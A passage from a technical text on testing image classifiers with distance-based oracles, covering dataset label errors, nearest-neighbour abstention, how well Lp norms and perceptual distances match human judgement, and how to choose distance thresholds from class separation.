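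A dataset can contain identical images with conflicting labels. Kisel and colleagues found 797 ImageNet validation images with an identical copy in the training set, and in every case the copy had a different label. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) counts the training images instead, and reports 831 that duplicate validation images. The validation set also contains 29 pairs of identical images with different labels. Such conflicts arise easily because ImageNet's builders searched the web for each class and asked workers only whether that object appeared in the picture, so the same photograph could be added under two labels.

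Suppose a tester uses the training images as references and tests a network on one of these 797 validation images, unchanged. The nearest reference is at distance zero in every norm, so no distance threshold can exclude the image. If the oracle compares the network's answer with the reference's recorded label, a network that gives the validation label fails. If the oracle instead compares the network's predictions for the two images, the test always passes, because the network gives identical pixels the same answer. Searching for pairs at distance zero before testing starts would find all these conflicts.

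### What one wrong label does to the tests

The effect of a wrong label depends on what the network's output is compared with. For example, a reference might show a seven but be labelled "one", while all the tests generated from it still show a seven.

| What the oracle compares with the network's answer | If the network reads the reference as "seven" | If the network reads the reference as "one" |
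|---|---|---|
| The recorded label | "seven" fails, "one" passes | "seven" fails, "one" passes |
| The network's prediction for the reference | "seven" passes, "one" fails | "seven" fails, "one" passes |
| The same prediction, after the tester drops references where it differs from the recorded label | no tests, because the tester dropped the reference | "seven" fails, "one" passes |

Comparison with the recorded label is thus the most vulnerable to labelling errors, although the previous section recommended it as a correction for the network's mistakes. Dropping the references that the network appears to misclassify, as Vekariya and colleagues did, removes most of this risk, but only when the network does not repeat the labelling error.

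Networks repeat such errors, and larger ones seem to do so more. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 networks on the ImageNet images whose labels they had corrected. NASNet, a large network, ranked first against the original wrong labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. The images were all held out from training, so the networks had learned the labellers' habits rather than memorised the labels. The risk is probably greater when the references are mislabelled training images, because training pushes the network towards those wrong labels.

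An error in a reference input's label affects every test derived from that input. DeepConcolic, for example, began its neuron-coverage runs from a single image. If a tester judges such a run against the image's recorded label and that label is wrong, hardly any of the verdicts are reliable.

Even rare label errors can account for many of the reported failures if the network is accurate. Suppose a network errs on 1 per cent of the generated tests, the tester generates equally many tests from each reference, and the oracle uses the recorded labels. About 35 per cent of the reported failures would be correct answers with CIFAR-10's label error rate of 0.54 per cent, and about 86 per cent with CIFAR-100's rate of 5.85 per cent.

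The same errors appear in published robustness benchmarks. ImageNet-C, a standard collection of corrupted photographs, takes its images and labels from ImageNet. Test sets built from new images of the same classes also contain wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues examined six of these sets, looking only at images on which two very different models agreed, and estimated label error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as on comparable ImageNet images. They estimated that at least 2,861 of the 50,889 drawings in ImageNet-Sketch are mislabelled.

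### A nearest-neighbour classifier that can abstain

Correct labels are not enough, because the oracle also has to transfer them to new images. The nearest-reference rule does this in the same way as one of the oldest methods in machine learning. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new input by finding the closest labelled example and copying its label. If r(x′) is the reference nearest to x′, and the labels are correct, the oracle expects the answer

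F(r(x′)) if ‖x′ − r(x′)‖ ≤ b, and has no expectation otherwise.

This is a one-nearest-neighbour classifier that abstains beyond b, and a test fails when the network disagrees with it. The procedure is therefore a kind of differential testing in which the second network is a nearest-neighbour classifier. (In the 2018 version, which compares predictions, the copied label is the network's own.)

This classifier is often inaccurate on raw pixels. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured its accuracy on test images in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, using the training images as references and setting no limit on distance.

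| Norm | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 82.2% | 27.1% | 11.2% |
| L1 | 96.3% | 39.6% | 19.8% |
| L2 | 96.9% | 35.5% | 17.6% |
| L-infinity | 78.9% | 18.2% | 4.5% |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent on the first two datasets and 1 per cent on CIFAR-100. An ordinary neural network in the same paper scored 92.9 per cent on CIFAR-10. Without a threshold, an L-infinity oracle would mark that network's correct labels as wrong on at least 74 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images.

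The threshold makes the method usable by restricting it to inputs that have close neighbours. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) describes a critical distance around each input, within which the labels of the nearest examples are a good guide to the input's own label. This distance depends on how quickly the labels change in that region and on how much error is tolerable, but not on the number of examples. More examples help only by making it more likely that some fall close enough. The low scores in the table average over all test images, most of which have no close neighbour.

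Within a small radius, labels copied from the nearest training image can be perfectly accurate on real photographs. The usual L-infinity threshold for CIFAR-10 is 0.031, and Yang and colleagues found no test image within 0.22 of a training image from another class. A nearest-neighbour classifier that abstained whenever the nearest training image was more than 0.031 away would therefore never copy a label from the wrong class on that test set. The result does not carry over to generated images, because a program can change them in ways that do not occur in photographs. It also does not show how often the classifier would abstain.

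### How many real inputs are in range

The nearest-neighbour errors show that abstention would be common. For 81.8 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images, the nearest training image in L-infinity distance belongs to another class and is at least 0.22 away. Every other training image is at least as far, so at least 81.8 per cent of the test set has no training image within 0.031. The same argument applies to two other collections, including Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

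| Dataset | Usual L-infinity threshold | Test images that must be out of range | Their least possible distance from any training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | at least 21.1% | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | at least 81.8% | 0.22 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | at least 78.9% | 0.22 |

The MNIST images in the table would also be out of range at 0.3, the limit in the concolic experiments. Those experiments set the L0 limit at 100 pixels. The measurements by Park and colleagues imply that at least 72.9 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images differ from every training image in 280 pixels or more.

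The true shares are probably much higher, since the argument counts only images whose nearest neighbour has the wrong class. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), a study of attacks that reconstruct training data, measured the distance from each held-out image to the nearest training image of any class. With pixels running from −1 to 1, the average mean-squared difference was 0.0696 for MNIST and 0.1284 for CIFAR-10, which correspond to root-mean-square differences of 0.13 and 0.18 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest difference in any one pixel is at least the root-mean-square difference, so an image at the average distance is out of range at the usual thresholds for both datasets. The nearest training image of the same class is at least as far away.

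For CIFAR-10, the number of test images in range may be close to zero. Two images within 0.031 of each other differ by no more than about 8 of 255 brightness levels at any point. Barz and Denzler found no pairs in CIFAR-10 in which almost all pixels were approximately identical. Their search could have missed a few, because a network proposed the pairs and one person judged them.

A distance-based oracle can therefore judge the inputs that a generator makes close to the references, but it could not judge most new photographs. The inputs it cannot judge may also be riskier. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) found that networks trained to resist attack were more vulnerable on test images far from the training data, with distance measured in the network's internal features. On MNIST, rescaling and shifting the pixel values was enough to produce such images.

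Collecting more references closes the gap slowly. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives the calculation for references on a regular grid. Suppose real inputs vary in k independent ways and fill a k-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. For every input to be within L2 distance δ of a reference, the grid spacing can be at most 2δ/√k, which requires about (√k/(2δ))^k references. With k = 10 and δ = 0.3, that is about 16 million. Halving δ multiplies the number by 1,024.

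#### The volume calculation

Another way to express the oracle's reach is as a share of all possible inputs. An MNIST image is a point in a cube with 784 dimensions and sides of length 1. The points within 0.3 of a reference in L-infinity form a smaller cube with sides of at most 0.6, and so fill at most

0.6^784 ≈ 10^−174

of the space. All 60,000 training images together cover less than 10^−169. The real figure is smaller still, because most MNIST pixels are black and can move in only one direction. Around an image with only pure black and pure white pixels, the sides shrink to 0.3 and the share to about 10^−410.

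These numbers show that no test suite can come close to covering the input space, but they are a poor measure of how well the references cover the inputs that occur in real use. Volume weights every possible image equally, and nearly all possible images are static that nobody would submit to a digit reader. If real digits always left one corner pixel black, the set of real digits would have zero volume. References that covered a negligible share of the space could therefore be close to every digit anyone writes, or to none of them.

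*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* makes a fairer comparison by considering only the region close to real data. It concludes that, at realistic training-set sizes, balls around the training points cover "almost nothing" even of this region, because their combined volume shrinks faster than the region's as the number of surplus dimensions grows. For a system in use, though, the probability that an input falls in range matters more than the volume covered. This probability depends on the system's operational profile, and a tester can estimate it directly by collecting fresh inputs from users and finding the fraction that lie within b of a reference.

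## The distance measure

The way the tester measures distance affects how many inputs fall in range and whether a reference's label holds for them. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) describes two requirements for a distance limit. Closeness is sufficient if every image within the limit looks like the original to a person, and necessary if every image that looks like the original lies within the limit.

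Sharif and colleagues were concerned with visual similarity, but their demands that closeness be both sufficient and necessary also apply to labels. If closeness is not sufficient for a shared label, an in-range image may have a different true label from its reference, and the oracle's verdict may be wrong. If images can also share a label without being close, the oracle returns no verdict on some images whose labels are clear.

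### Which changes each norm counts as small

Here are four possible changes to an MNIST digit. The first moves a white stroke, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, sideways by one pixel, which turns 20 pixels black and 20 others white. The second changes every pixel by 0.2, lightening the dark ones and darkening the light ones. The third draws a white line of six pixels across the open top of a 4, which makes it a 9. The fourth draws the same line in dark grey.

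| Change | True label | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke moves by one pixel | same | 40 | 40 | 6.3 | 1 |
| Every pixel changes by 0.2 | same | 784 | 156.8 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| White line closes the 4 | different | 6 | 6 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Grey line closes the 4 | debatable | 6 | 1.8 | 0.73 | 0.3 |

In L0, L1 and L2, the white line that turns the 4 into a 9 is a much smaller change than either harmless one. An L2 limit of 3 would admit the new 9 and exclude the 4 with the shifted stroke. L-infinity does a little better, but it gives the white line and the shifted stroke the same distance.

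Norms fail in this way because they give every pixel equal weight. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that some pixels, such as those that form edges, matter more to people than others.

Photographs can also change a lot by these measures and still show recognisably the same thing. Sharif and colleagues show two colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, a dog and a horse, that earlier researchers had slightly shifted and rotated. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 numbers in each picture changed. The L2 distances were at least 15.83, out of a possible 55.43, and the L-infinity distances at least 0.87, out of a possible 1. Both animals were still easy to recognise, but a network classified the dog as a cat and the horse as a truck. An oracle with any of the usual distance limits would have excluded both pictures as too far from the originals and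 missed two real faults.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give examples of the opposite error. They replaced a goldfinch in one ImageNet photograph with a pineapple (an L2 distance of 19) and a hermit crab in another with a strawberry (22). They then added random noise of exactly the same L2 size to the original photographs, and the noise was imperceptible. Any L2 limit that admits the noise on the goldfinch therefore admits the pineapple too. The noise is this faint because an L2 distance of 19, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 colour photograph, changes each by only 0.05.

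In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) looked for the closest MNIST digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. In L0 the closest pair was a 3 and a 7 that differed in 63 pixels, fewer than the 100 that DeepConcolic's experiments allowed. In L1 it was a 7 and a 9 at a distance of 19.9. Noisy copies of a single digit were further apart than these pairs in L0, L1 and L2. But both pairs differed by almost 1 in L-infinity, which Goodfellow took as a reason to prefer that norm for carrying labels over to new images.

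The preference is reasonable for digits drawn in black and white, where changing one digit into another usually means flipping some pixels between black and white. It is less safe for photographs, because an L-infinity limit lets every pixel change at once, and many faint changes can add up to a visible pattern. Tramèr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which changes of 16/255, or about 0.06, made a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain (both are ImageNet classes).

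### How people judge the same changes

Sharif and colleagues tested three norms with 399 people recruited online. Each person labelled 25 images, choosing from ten labels for each. One group saw unaltered images. A second saw versions altered to fool a network, and a third saw versions altered by a similar distance to mislead people as well. For L0, a researcher edited the third group's digits by hand, changing as few pixels as possible. For the other two norms, a program made the altered image structurally similar to the original for the second group and dissimilar for the third.

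| Norm | Images | Size of the change | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, altered to fool the network | Accuracy, altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 75 MNIST digits | 4.9% of pixels (network), 4.5% (people) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 | 100 CIFAR-10 photographs | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity | 100 CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The clearest result is for L0, where changing about 35 pixels made people misread nearly every digit. They were confident in their answers, at 4.19 on a five-point scale, so these digits really had changed class. With the photographs, people's confidence fell to about 3, so some of the pictures may have become hard to recognise without turning into anything else. An unrecognisable picture is still a bad test, because there is no correct label to compare with the network's answer.

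The researchers made these images deliberately, so the accuracies do not show how often a test generator would produce such an image by accident. Sharif and colleagues also note that smaller limits might have kept the labels correct.

In a second study, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested when people notice any change at all. They first surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 measured changes with a pixel norm, half of them because earlier papers had done so. They then showed people photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, with ten kinds of alteration for each. Participants pressed a key to strengthen an alteration one step at a time, and stopped when they could just see a difference. Of 68 participants, 42 passed all the attention checks.

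The L1 norm did not match perception, because versions of the same photograph with just-noticeable alterations were at very different distances from the original. For the panda, with brightness running from 0 to 255, the median distance was 8,928 when the alteration affected 96 scattered pixels and 1,068,581, about 120 times as large, when it came from a standard adversarial attack.

Sen and colleagues could also rule out every other pixel norm with one comparison. Suppose an alteration changes 288 of the numbers in an image, each by the same amount a. Its size is then

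a × 288^(1/p)

for any p above zero. Two alterations of this kind are equally large exactly when their values of a are equal, whatever p is, so people should notice both at the same a. On the cat photograph, the median was 62 when the changes were scattered at random and 37 when they were around the eyes. No choice of p can account for that difference. The best approximation among the measures they tried was p = 3, which hardly anyone uses.

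People can notice a change in a picture without thinking that it shows a different object. For example, they can notice specks around a cat's eyes long before they doubt that it is a cat. The study therefore counts against norms as measures of visibility, and only indirectly against using them to judge whether a label still applies. Its finding about the eyes is relevant to labels, because a change to the part of a picture that identifies the object is also more likely to change which object the picture shows.

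Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, produced evidence that is kinder to L2 than their own conclusion. They applied six attacks at five strengths to twelve ImageNet photographs and had 18 people rate the damage in the 360 results, from imperceptible to very annoying. They then compared the ratings with three norms and fifteen measures of image quality, and concluded that norms were unsuitable. These are some of the rank correlations, where 1 would mean that a measure put the images in the same order as people did:

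| Measure | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Most apparent distortion, the best of the fifteen | 0.973 |
| L2 | 0.958 |
| Structural similarity | 0.939 |
| L0 | 0.915 |
| L-infinity | 0.645 |

Only one of the fifteen alternatives ranked the images better than L2. Structural similarity had a higher linear correlation, another of the paper's measures, than L2 (0.936 against 0.914). Ranking matters more for an oracle, because squaring or otherwise rescaling a distance changes the value of b but not which inputs are in range.

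The two studies are compatible. All six of Fezza's attacks follow a network's gradient and add something like noise to the picture, and L2 is a good measure of how much noise there is. Sen and colleagues compared different kinds of change, such as scattered dots, solid rectangles and attacks. Testers can therefore rely on L2 more when their generator makes only one kind of change than when it makes several.

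The evidence against L1 as a ranking is weaker still. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) showed twenty students and researchers ten images from CIFAR-10 and a collection of German traffic signs. For each image, participants picked the five closest matches from up to 20 altered versions. Their choices differed from the group's by an average of 0.73 out of five, while the five closest in L1 differed from the group's by 1.18. Salamati and colleagues concluded that L1 ranks images differently from people. But L1 matched about 3.8 of the group's five choices, compared with about 4.3 for the average participant, a gap of only half a choice measured on only ten images.

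### A distance that agrees with the true labels

Tramèr and colleagues define what it would take for a distance to agree with human labels completely. In the notation used earlier, where F(x) is the true label of x, a distance is aligned with the labels if

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever F(x₁) = F(x) and F(x₂) ≠ F(x).

Under an aligned distance measure, every 7 would be closer to every other 7, however oddly written, than to any digit of another class. The examples of the pineapple and the shifted stroke show that L2 is not aligned.

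Their Lemma 4 states that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a classifier that makes no mistakes. The proof shows that anyone who has one can easily make the other. Suppose first that a tester has an aligned distance for handwritten digits:

1. The tester picks one correctly labelled example of each digit, ten images in all.
2. A new image x arrives, and its true label, which the tester does not know, is "seven".
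3. The example of a 7 has the same true label as x, and the other nine examples do not. By the definition, the example of a 7 is closer to x than any of the others.
4. The tester copies the label of the nearest example, and the answer is correct.

The same steps work for any digit, so ten images and a nearest-neighbour rule would classify all of them perfectly. (The published proof takes a longer route, through sequences of inputs at growing and shrinking distances, but the definition gives the result directly.)

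Conversely, a tester who had a perfect classifier could define the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it does not. This distance is aligned, but it contains no information beyond the classifier's labels. A tester who had either the classifier or the distance could use it as the oracle and would not need nearby reference inputs.

#### What the oracle needs

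Lemma 4 does not rule out a distance-based oracle, because the oracle requires truth proximity only within b of each reference, which is much weaker than alignment. An ordinary norm can meet this requirement if b is small enough. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, report that researchers usually limit L2 changes on ImageNet to 3, far below the 19 that it took to insert the pineapple. If painting over an object changes each colour value by 0.5, an L2 distance of 3 is enough to cover only 12 pixels. That is negligible in a portrait of a goldfinch, but it may be enough to cover a distant traffic light.

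A smaller limit leaves more inputs unjudged. For the goldfinch, no L2 limit admits the harmless noise and excludes the pineapple, so a tester who wants to be safe has to exclude both. The difficulty in Lemma 4 returns as the tester tries to judge more inputs. If every possible digit were within b of some reference, and no reference had a digit of another class within b, then copying the label of any reference within b would classify every digit correctly, which would make the oracle a perfect classifier. The oracle avoids this difficulty only by leaving most inputs unjudged, as it does with nearly all new CIFAR-10 photographs at the usual threshold.

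The practical question about any other distance is therefore whether it lets the tester judge more harmless changes without letting in harmful ones.

### Structural similarity

Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images. Engineers designed it to measure the damage that compression does to pictures. For a small window of pixels, its value is the product of three fractions:

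(2μμ′ + C₁)/(μ² + μ′² + C₁) × (2σσ′ + C₂)/(σ² + σ′² + C₂) × (s + C₃)/(σσ′ + C₃)

Here μ and μ′ are the average brightness of the window in each image, σ and σ′ are the standard deviations, and s is the covariance, which is high when the same pixels are bright in both. The constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ keep the fractions stable when the other terms are close to zero. The window slides across the image, and the score is the average over all positions. Identical images score 1, so a tester can use 1 − SSIM as a distance.

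The L2 experiment by Sharif and colleagues shows that SSIM can reflect differences in recognisability that a norm misses. All the altered photographs were at an L2 distance of 6, but people recognised 89 per cent of those made with high SSIM and 57 per cent of those made with low SSIM.

But SSIM alone makes both kinds of error. The slightly rotated horse scores only 0.36 against the original. In another of Sharif's examples, pictures of two different animals score 0.89, while a noisy copy of the first picture scores 0.77 against the original. Swapping one actor's face for another's gives 0.95, again higher than the score for added noise.

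Some testers require an image to meet both an L2 limit and an SSIM limit. This excludes some harmful changes that would pass one limit alone, but the rotated horse is still rejected. If meeting either limit were enough, the horse might be accepted under some more tolerant measure, but so would every harmful change that meets either limit. Sharif and colleagues make this point about combined measures in general, and recommend checking with people until someone finds a better measure.

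Sen and colleagues tested a simpler alternative, the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. They applied it to the distributions of pixel values in the two images, and it fitted the just-noticeable differences badly. It is also flawed as a guide to labels, because shuffling all the pixels in a photograph turns it into static but leaves the distribution unchanged, so the distance between the photograph and the static is zero.

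### Distances learned by neural networks

A learned perceptual distance measures how differently the neurons in several layers of a trained network respond to two images. The best-known version is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). Because the neurons respond to edges, textures and parts of objects, shifting an image slightly should affect this distance less than it affects a pixel norm.

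*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used LPIPS in place of a norm to limit the size of attacks. Its perceptual study covered several types of attack, including ones that bend or recolour an image, each at three strengths. LPIPS distances computed with AlexNet, an older image classifier, had a correlation of 0.94 with people's judgements. Because the attacks were varied, this is better evidence that LPIPS matches human perception than a high correlation on a single kind of noise would be.

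The neural network that computes a learned distance has faults of its own. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible changes to images often reverse which ones such a measure rates as more alike, while people's opinions stay the same. A tester who uses a learned distance is therefore using one neural network to judge whether tests of another are fair. A generator that searches hard for failing tests within the distance limit may find images for which the distance is wrong.

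Results from Sen and colleagues suggest a problem with measuring distance using the same network that is being tested. They measured distance by the activity in the last hidden layer of Inception V3, the network that their attacks had targeted. For just-noticeable changes to the macaw, the median distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for one of the attacks. The large distance for the attack is unsurprising, because an attack works by changing the network's internal activity a lot while hardly changing the picture. An oracle that used this distance would therefore tend to put real adversarial examples out of range, even though it ought to catch them.

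### Distance inside an image generator

Dunn and colleagues measure distance by how much they change the process that generates an image. They use BigGAN, a network that generates an image from random numbers and the name of an ImageNet class. Its early layers affect large features, such as the position and shape of an object, and its later layers affect colours and fine texture. The method generates an image of, for example, a palace, then generates it again with small numbers added to the activations of the first six of the 18 layers. The distance is the L2 norm of all the added numbers.

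A small change of this kind can move a dog across a lawn, which is a huge change in pixels. In 1,000 trials, every test was further from its starting image than the usual pixel limits allow, in both L2 and L-infinity. The tests also revealed faults that pixel changes cannot expose. The researchers trained a network to tell palaces from castles by whether the sky was clear. The sky changed to match the new label in 67 per cent of the tests that made the network call a palace a castle, and in 73 per cent of those that made it call a castle a palace.

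Tests made for one network were also given to two others that had been trained to resist pixel changes. These two correctly classified 56 and 53 per cent of the pixel-based tests, but only 27 and 24 per cent of the tests from the generator. This suggests that the generator finds a different kind of fault. People judged that only about 80 per cent of its tests kept their label, so some of the tests are unfair, but the other 20 per cent cannot explain the whole gap.

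In practice, a tester can compute the distance only for pictures that the generator made, not for two existing photographs, because it measures what the tester added during generation. The method also cannot test a network on pictures that the generator cannot produce. Dunn and colleagues trained another network to associate leaves with oranges and no leaves with lemons. The fault was visible in 69 per cent of tests that started from an orange but in only 11 per cent of those that started from a lemon, probably because BigGAN seldom puts leaves around lemons.

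The search also did not penalise distance. It began with no change and increased the change until the network made the required error. Dunn and colleagues found that this kept the distance acceptably small. A more robust network would presumably need larger changes before it failed, and more of those changes might alter the true label. Without a fixed limit on distance, the oracle could therefore be least reliable for the most robust networks.

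### Severity of a named corruption

When a tester adds fog or blur with a program, the program's own setting can serve as the distance. A test is in range if, say, its fog strength is 3 or less. ImageNet-C, the collection of corrupted photographs mentioned earlier, has five levels of severity for each type of corruption. This distance is trivial to compute, and an engineer can understand "correct in fog up to level 3" more easily than an L2 distance of 40.

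Salamati and colleagues turned to a measure like this after a change of about 4 per cent in L1 made a stop sign look fuzzy. They multiplied the red, green and blue values of an image by three factors between 0 and 1, and used 3 minus the sum of the factors as the distance. With this measure, their search found a misclassified version of every traffic sign and CIFAR-10 photograph they tried. But a severity like this can be crude. Darkening all three colours by a third, which leaves a dim sign, gives the same distance of 1 as removing red completely, which could turn a red sign black.

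Severity levels are not comparable between corruptions either. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, found that weather effects were harder than noise at the same nominal severity, and that the strongest weather and digital effects tended to remove most of the useful information in a picture. A tester therefore needs a separate limit for each corruption. Even then, one level of fog can hide a distant sign and leave a near one readable, because the level doesn't depend on what is in the picture. Severity levels also can't measure a change that is not on the list of corruptions.

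### Distances that depend on direction

Muthukumar and colleagues start from the observation that the direction of a change matters as well as its size. Moving a picture of a rose hip towards a picture of another class is more dangerous than adding noise of the same size. Their measure, projected displacement, scores a change by how far it goes towards known examples of other classes:

1. For a labelled image x, take a set of training images x̃ from other classes. On ImageNet the default is 50 representative images per class, or 49,950 in all.
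2. For each x̃, find the direction u that leads from x straight to x̃.
3. Measure how far the change δ moves x in that direction, counting any movement away from x̃ as zero.
4. Divide by half the distance from x to x̃, and take the largest result over all x̃.

As a formula,

threat(x, δ) = max over x̃ of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / (½‖x̃ − x‖),

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is the length of δ in the direction u and the bars denote L2 distance. A threat of 1 means that the image has gone halfway to an example of another class.

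Suppose that images had only two pixels, with x at (0, 0) and a single image of another class at (4, 0). Four changes with the same L2 size of 2 get very different scores:

| Direction of the change | δ | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the other class | (2, 0) | 1 |
| Diagonally towards it | (1.41, 1.41) | 0.71 |
| Sideways | (0, 2) | 0 |
| Away from it | (−2, 0) | 0 |

The paper also defines an exact version, which divides by the distance at which the true label first changes in each direction. Any change that alters the label then scores at least 1, so a limit just below 1 would make the oracle's assumption true for every reference. But computing the exact version requires the true label of every input along the way, and anyone who had those labels would already have a perfect classifier. The practical version replaces those labels with training images and a guess that the label changes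 about halfway.

Muthukumar and colleagues compared the practical version of projected displacement with L2, L-infinity and DreamSim, a learned distance tuned on human judgements of similarity. Their harmless changes were 30 corruptions, applied at five severities to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, and their harmful changes replaced one photograph with another from a different class. Many of the corruptions were as large in L-infinity as a complete replacement, so no L-infinity limit could separate the two groups. Projected displacement and DreamSim both allowed a limit that excluded the replacements and admitted most of the corruptions. Projected displacement also needs no additional trained network, and a generator can easily bring a change back within its limit, whereas doing so with DreamSim is slow and approximate.

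Replacing the whole photograph is an easy case, though, and the measure is likely to miss subtler changes. A change cannot move an image further in any direction than the change's own L2 size. The pineapple has an L2 size of 19, so its threat could reach 1 only if a representative image from another class were within 38 of the goldfinch. On a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, that would be a root-mean-square difference of about 0.1 per colour value. Unrelated photographs are seldom that similar. Even in CIFAR-10, where the pictures are much smaller, the same difference averages 0.18 for the nearest training image. The measure would therefore probably class the pineapple as a safe change. Testers can supply masks showing where the object is, which might catch such a replacement, but they would need one for every reference.

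## The distance threshold

After choosing a distance measure, the tester must also set a threshold b, the distance beyond which the oracle gives no verdict. If b is too small, the oracle misses faults that appear only after a larger change. If b is too large, some test inputs in range have a different true label from their reference, so the oracle checks the network's output against the wrong label.

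The altered 4s from the previous section illustrate both errors. In L-infinity, changing every pixel by 0.2 is a distance of 0.2 and leaves the digit a 4, while adding the grey line that may turn it into a 9 is a distance of 0.3. A threshold of 0.1 excludes both images, so testing doesn't detect a network that misreads the first. A threshold of 0.4 admits both, so a network that reads the second as a 9 fails, perhaps wrongly. A threshold of 0.25 separates them, but it also excludes the 4 with the shifted stroke, which is still a 4 but is at a distance of 1.

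Tramèr and colleagues give a formula for the point at which b becomes too large for a single reference x. It is the size of the smallest change that turns x into a valid image of another class:

ε*(x) = min ‖Δ‖ over all changes Δ for which x + Δ is valid and F(x + Δ) ≠ F(x).

Every valid test input closer than ε*(x) to the reference x has the label the oracle expects. Some inputs within that distance may still be unrecognisable, because the definition of ε*(x) covers only valid inputs. The value differs between references, so a single threshold for a whole dataset has to stay below the smallest one. This threshold excludes inputs around the other references that the oracle could have judged correctly. Computing ε*(x) would require the true label of every nearby image, so testers estimate it or use a value from earlier work.

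### Thresholds in use

Most of the borrowed numbers come from research on adversarial examples. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard values for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which are the reference distances for AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks used to score networks on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks. The table adds values from other experiments, including some on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

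| Dataset | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1, 0.3 or 0.4 | 2 | |
| SVHN | 0.031 | | |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (0.031) | 0.5 | 12 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | | |
| ImageNet | 4/255 (0.016) | 3 | 40 |

For L0, the concolic experiments of 2018 allowed 100 pixels on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The usual argument for such limits is that people can hardly see the change. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call 8/255 in L-infinity the most common case for CIFAR and note that small limits often make changes imperceptible. Habit also influences the choice of limit. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, used the CIFAR-10 value of 0.031 in an experiment where a network decides whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot, although these images have little in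 common with CIFAR-10 photographs.

The MNIST limits are much larger, and a change of 0.3 in a black pixel is easy to see. Tramèr and colleagues describe MNIST as the only vision task on which researchers had made networks robust to sizeable changes. Their robustness helps to explain why the MNIST thresholds rose so high, but it gives no reason to think that an image changed that much keeps its correct label.

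The thresholds for a single dataset are not equivalent either. Changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 photograph by 8/255 stays within the L-infinity limit, but the change has an L2 size of 1.74, far over the limit of 0.5, and an L1 size of 96, far over the limit of 12. In the study by Scionis and colleagues, the network that ranked first for L-infinity on CIFAR-10 resisted attack on 66.7 per cent of images at 8/255 but on only 7.8 per cent at the standard L1 limit.

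### Class separation

A threshold can instead come from the data. Yang and colleagues measured the L-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest training image of a different class. The smallest such distance is the dataset's class separation.

| Dataset | Class separation | Half of it | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
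| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

Half the separation matters because of what happens when a test input z is in range of two references, x and y, from different classes. A detour through z cannot be shorter than the direct route from x to y, so

‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖x − z‖ + ‖z − y‖ ≤ 2b.

If 2b is smaller than the class separation, no two references from different classes are that close, and no such z exists. If 2b is equal to the separation or larger, the tester can construct one by taking the two closest references from different classes and averaging them pixel by pixel. The average lies halfway between them and is in range of both. The neighbourhoods of two classes are therefore disjoint only if 2b is below the class separation. (In L0, averaging does not work, but copying half of the differing pixels from one image and half from the other does,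 so the rule is the same.)

The L-infinity limit of 0.3 in the concolic experiments satisfies the rule on MNIST, since 0.6 is less than 0.737. It breaks the rule on CIFAR-10, where 0.3 is larger than the separation itself, so at least one unaltered training photograph is within the limit of a photograph from another class. The default of 1/4 in the released version of DeepConcolic also satisfies the rule on MNIST and breaks it on CIFAR-10. The limit of 32/255 that, according to Tramèr and colleagues, some recent defences for CIFAR-10 aim to withstand also breaks the rule on that dataset. In L0, Goodfellow's closest pair of MNIST digits differ in 63 pixels, which would allow a limit of at most 31, so the limit of 100 breaks the rule.

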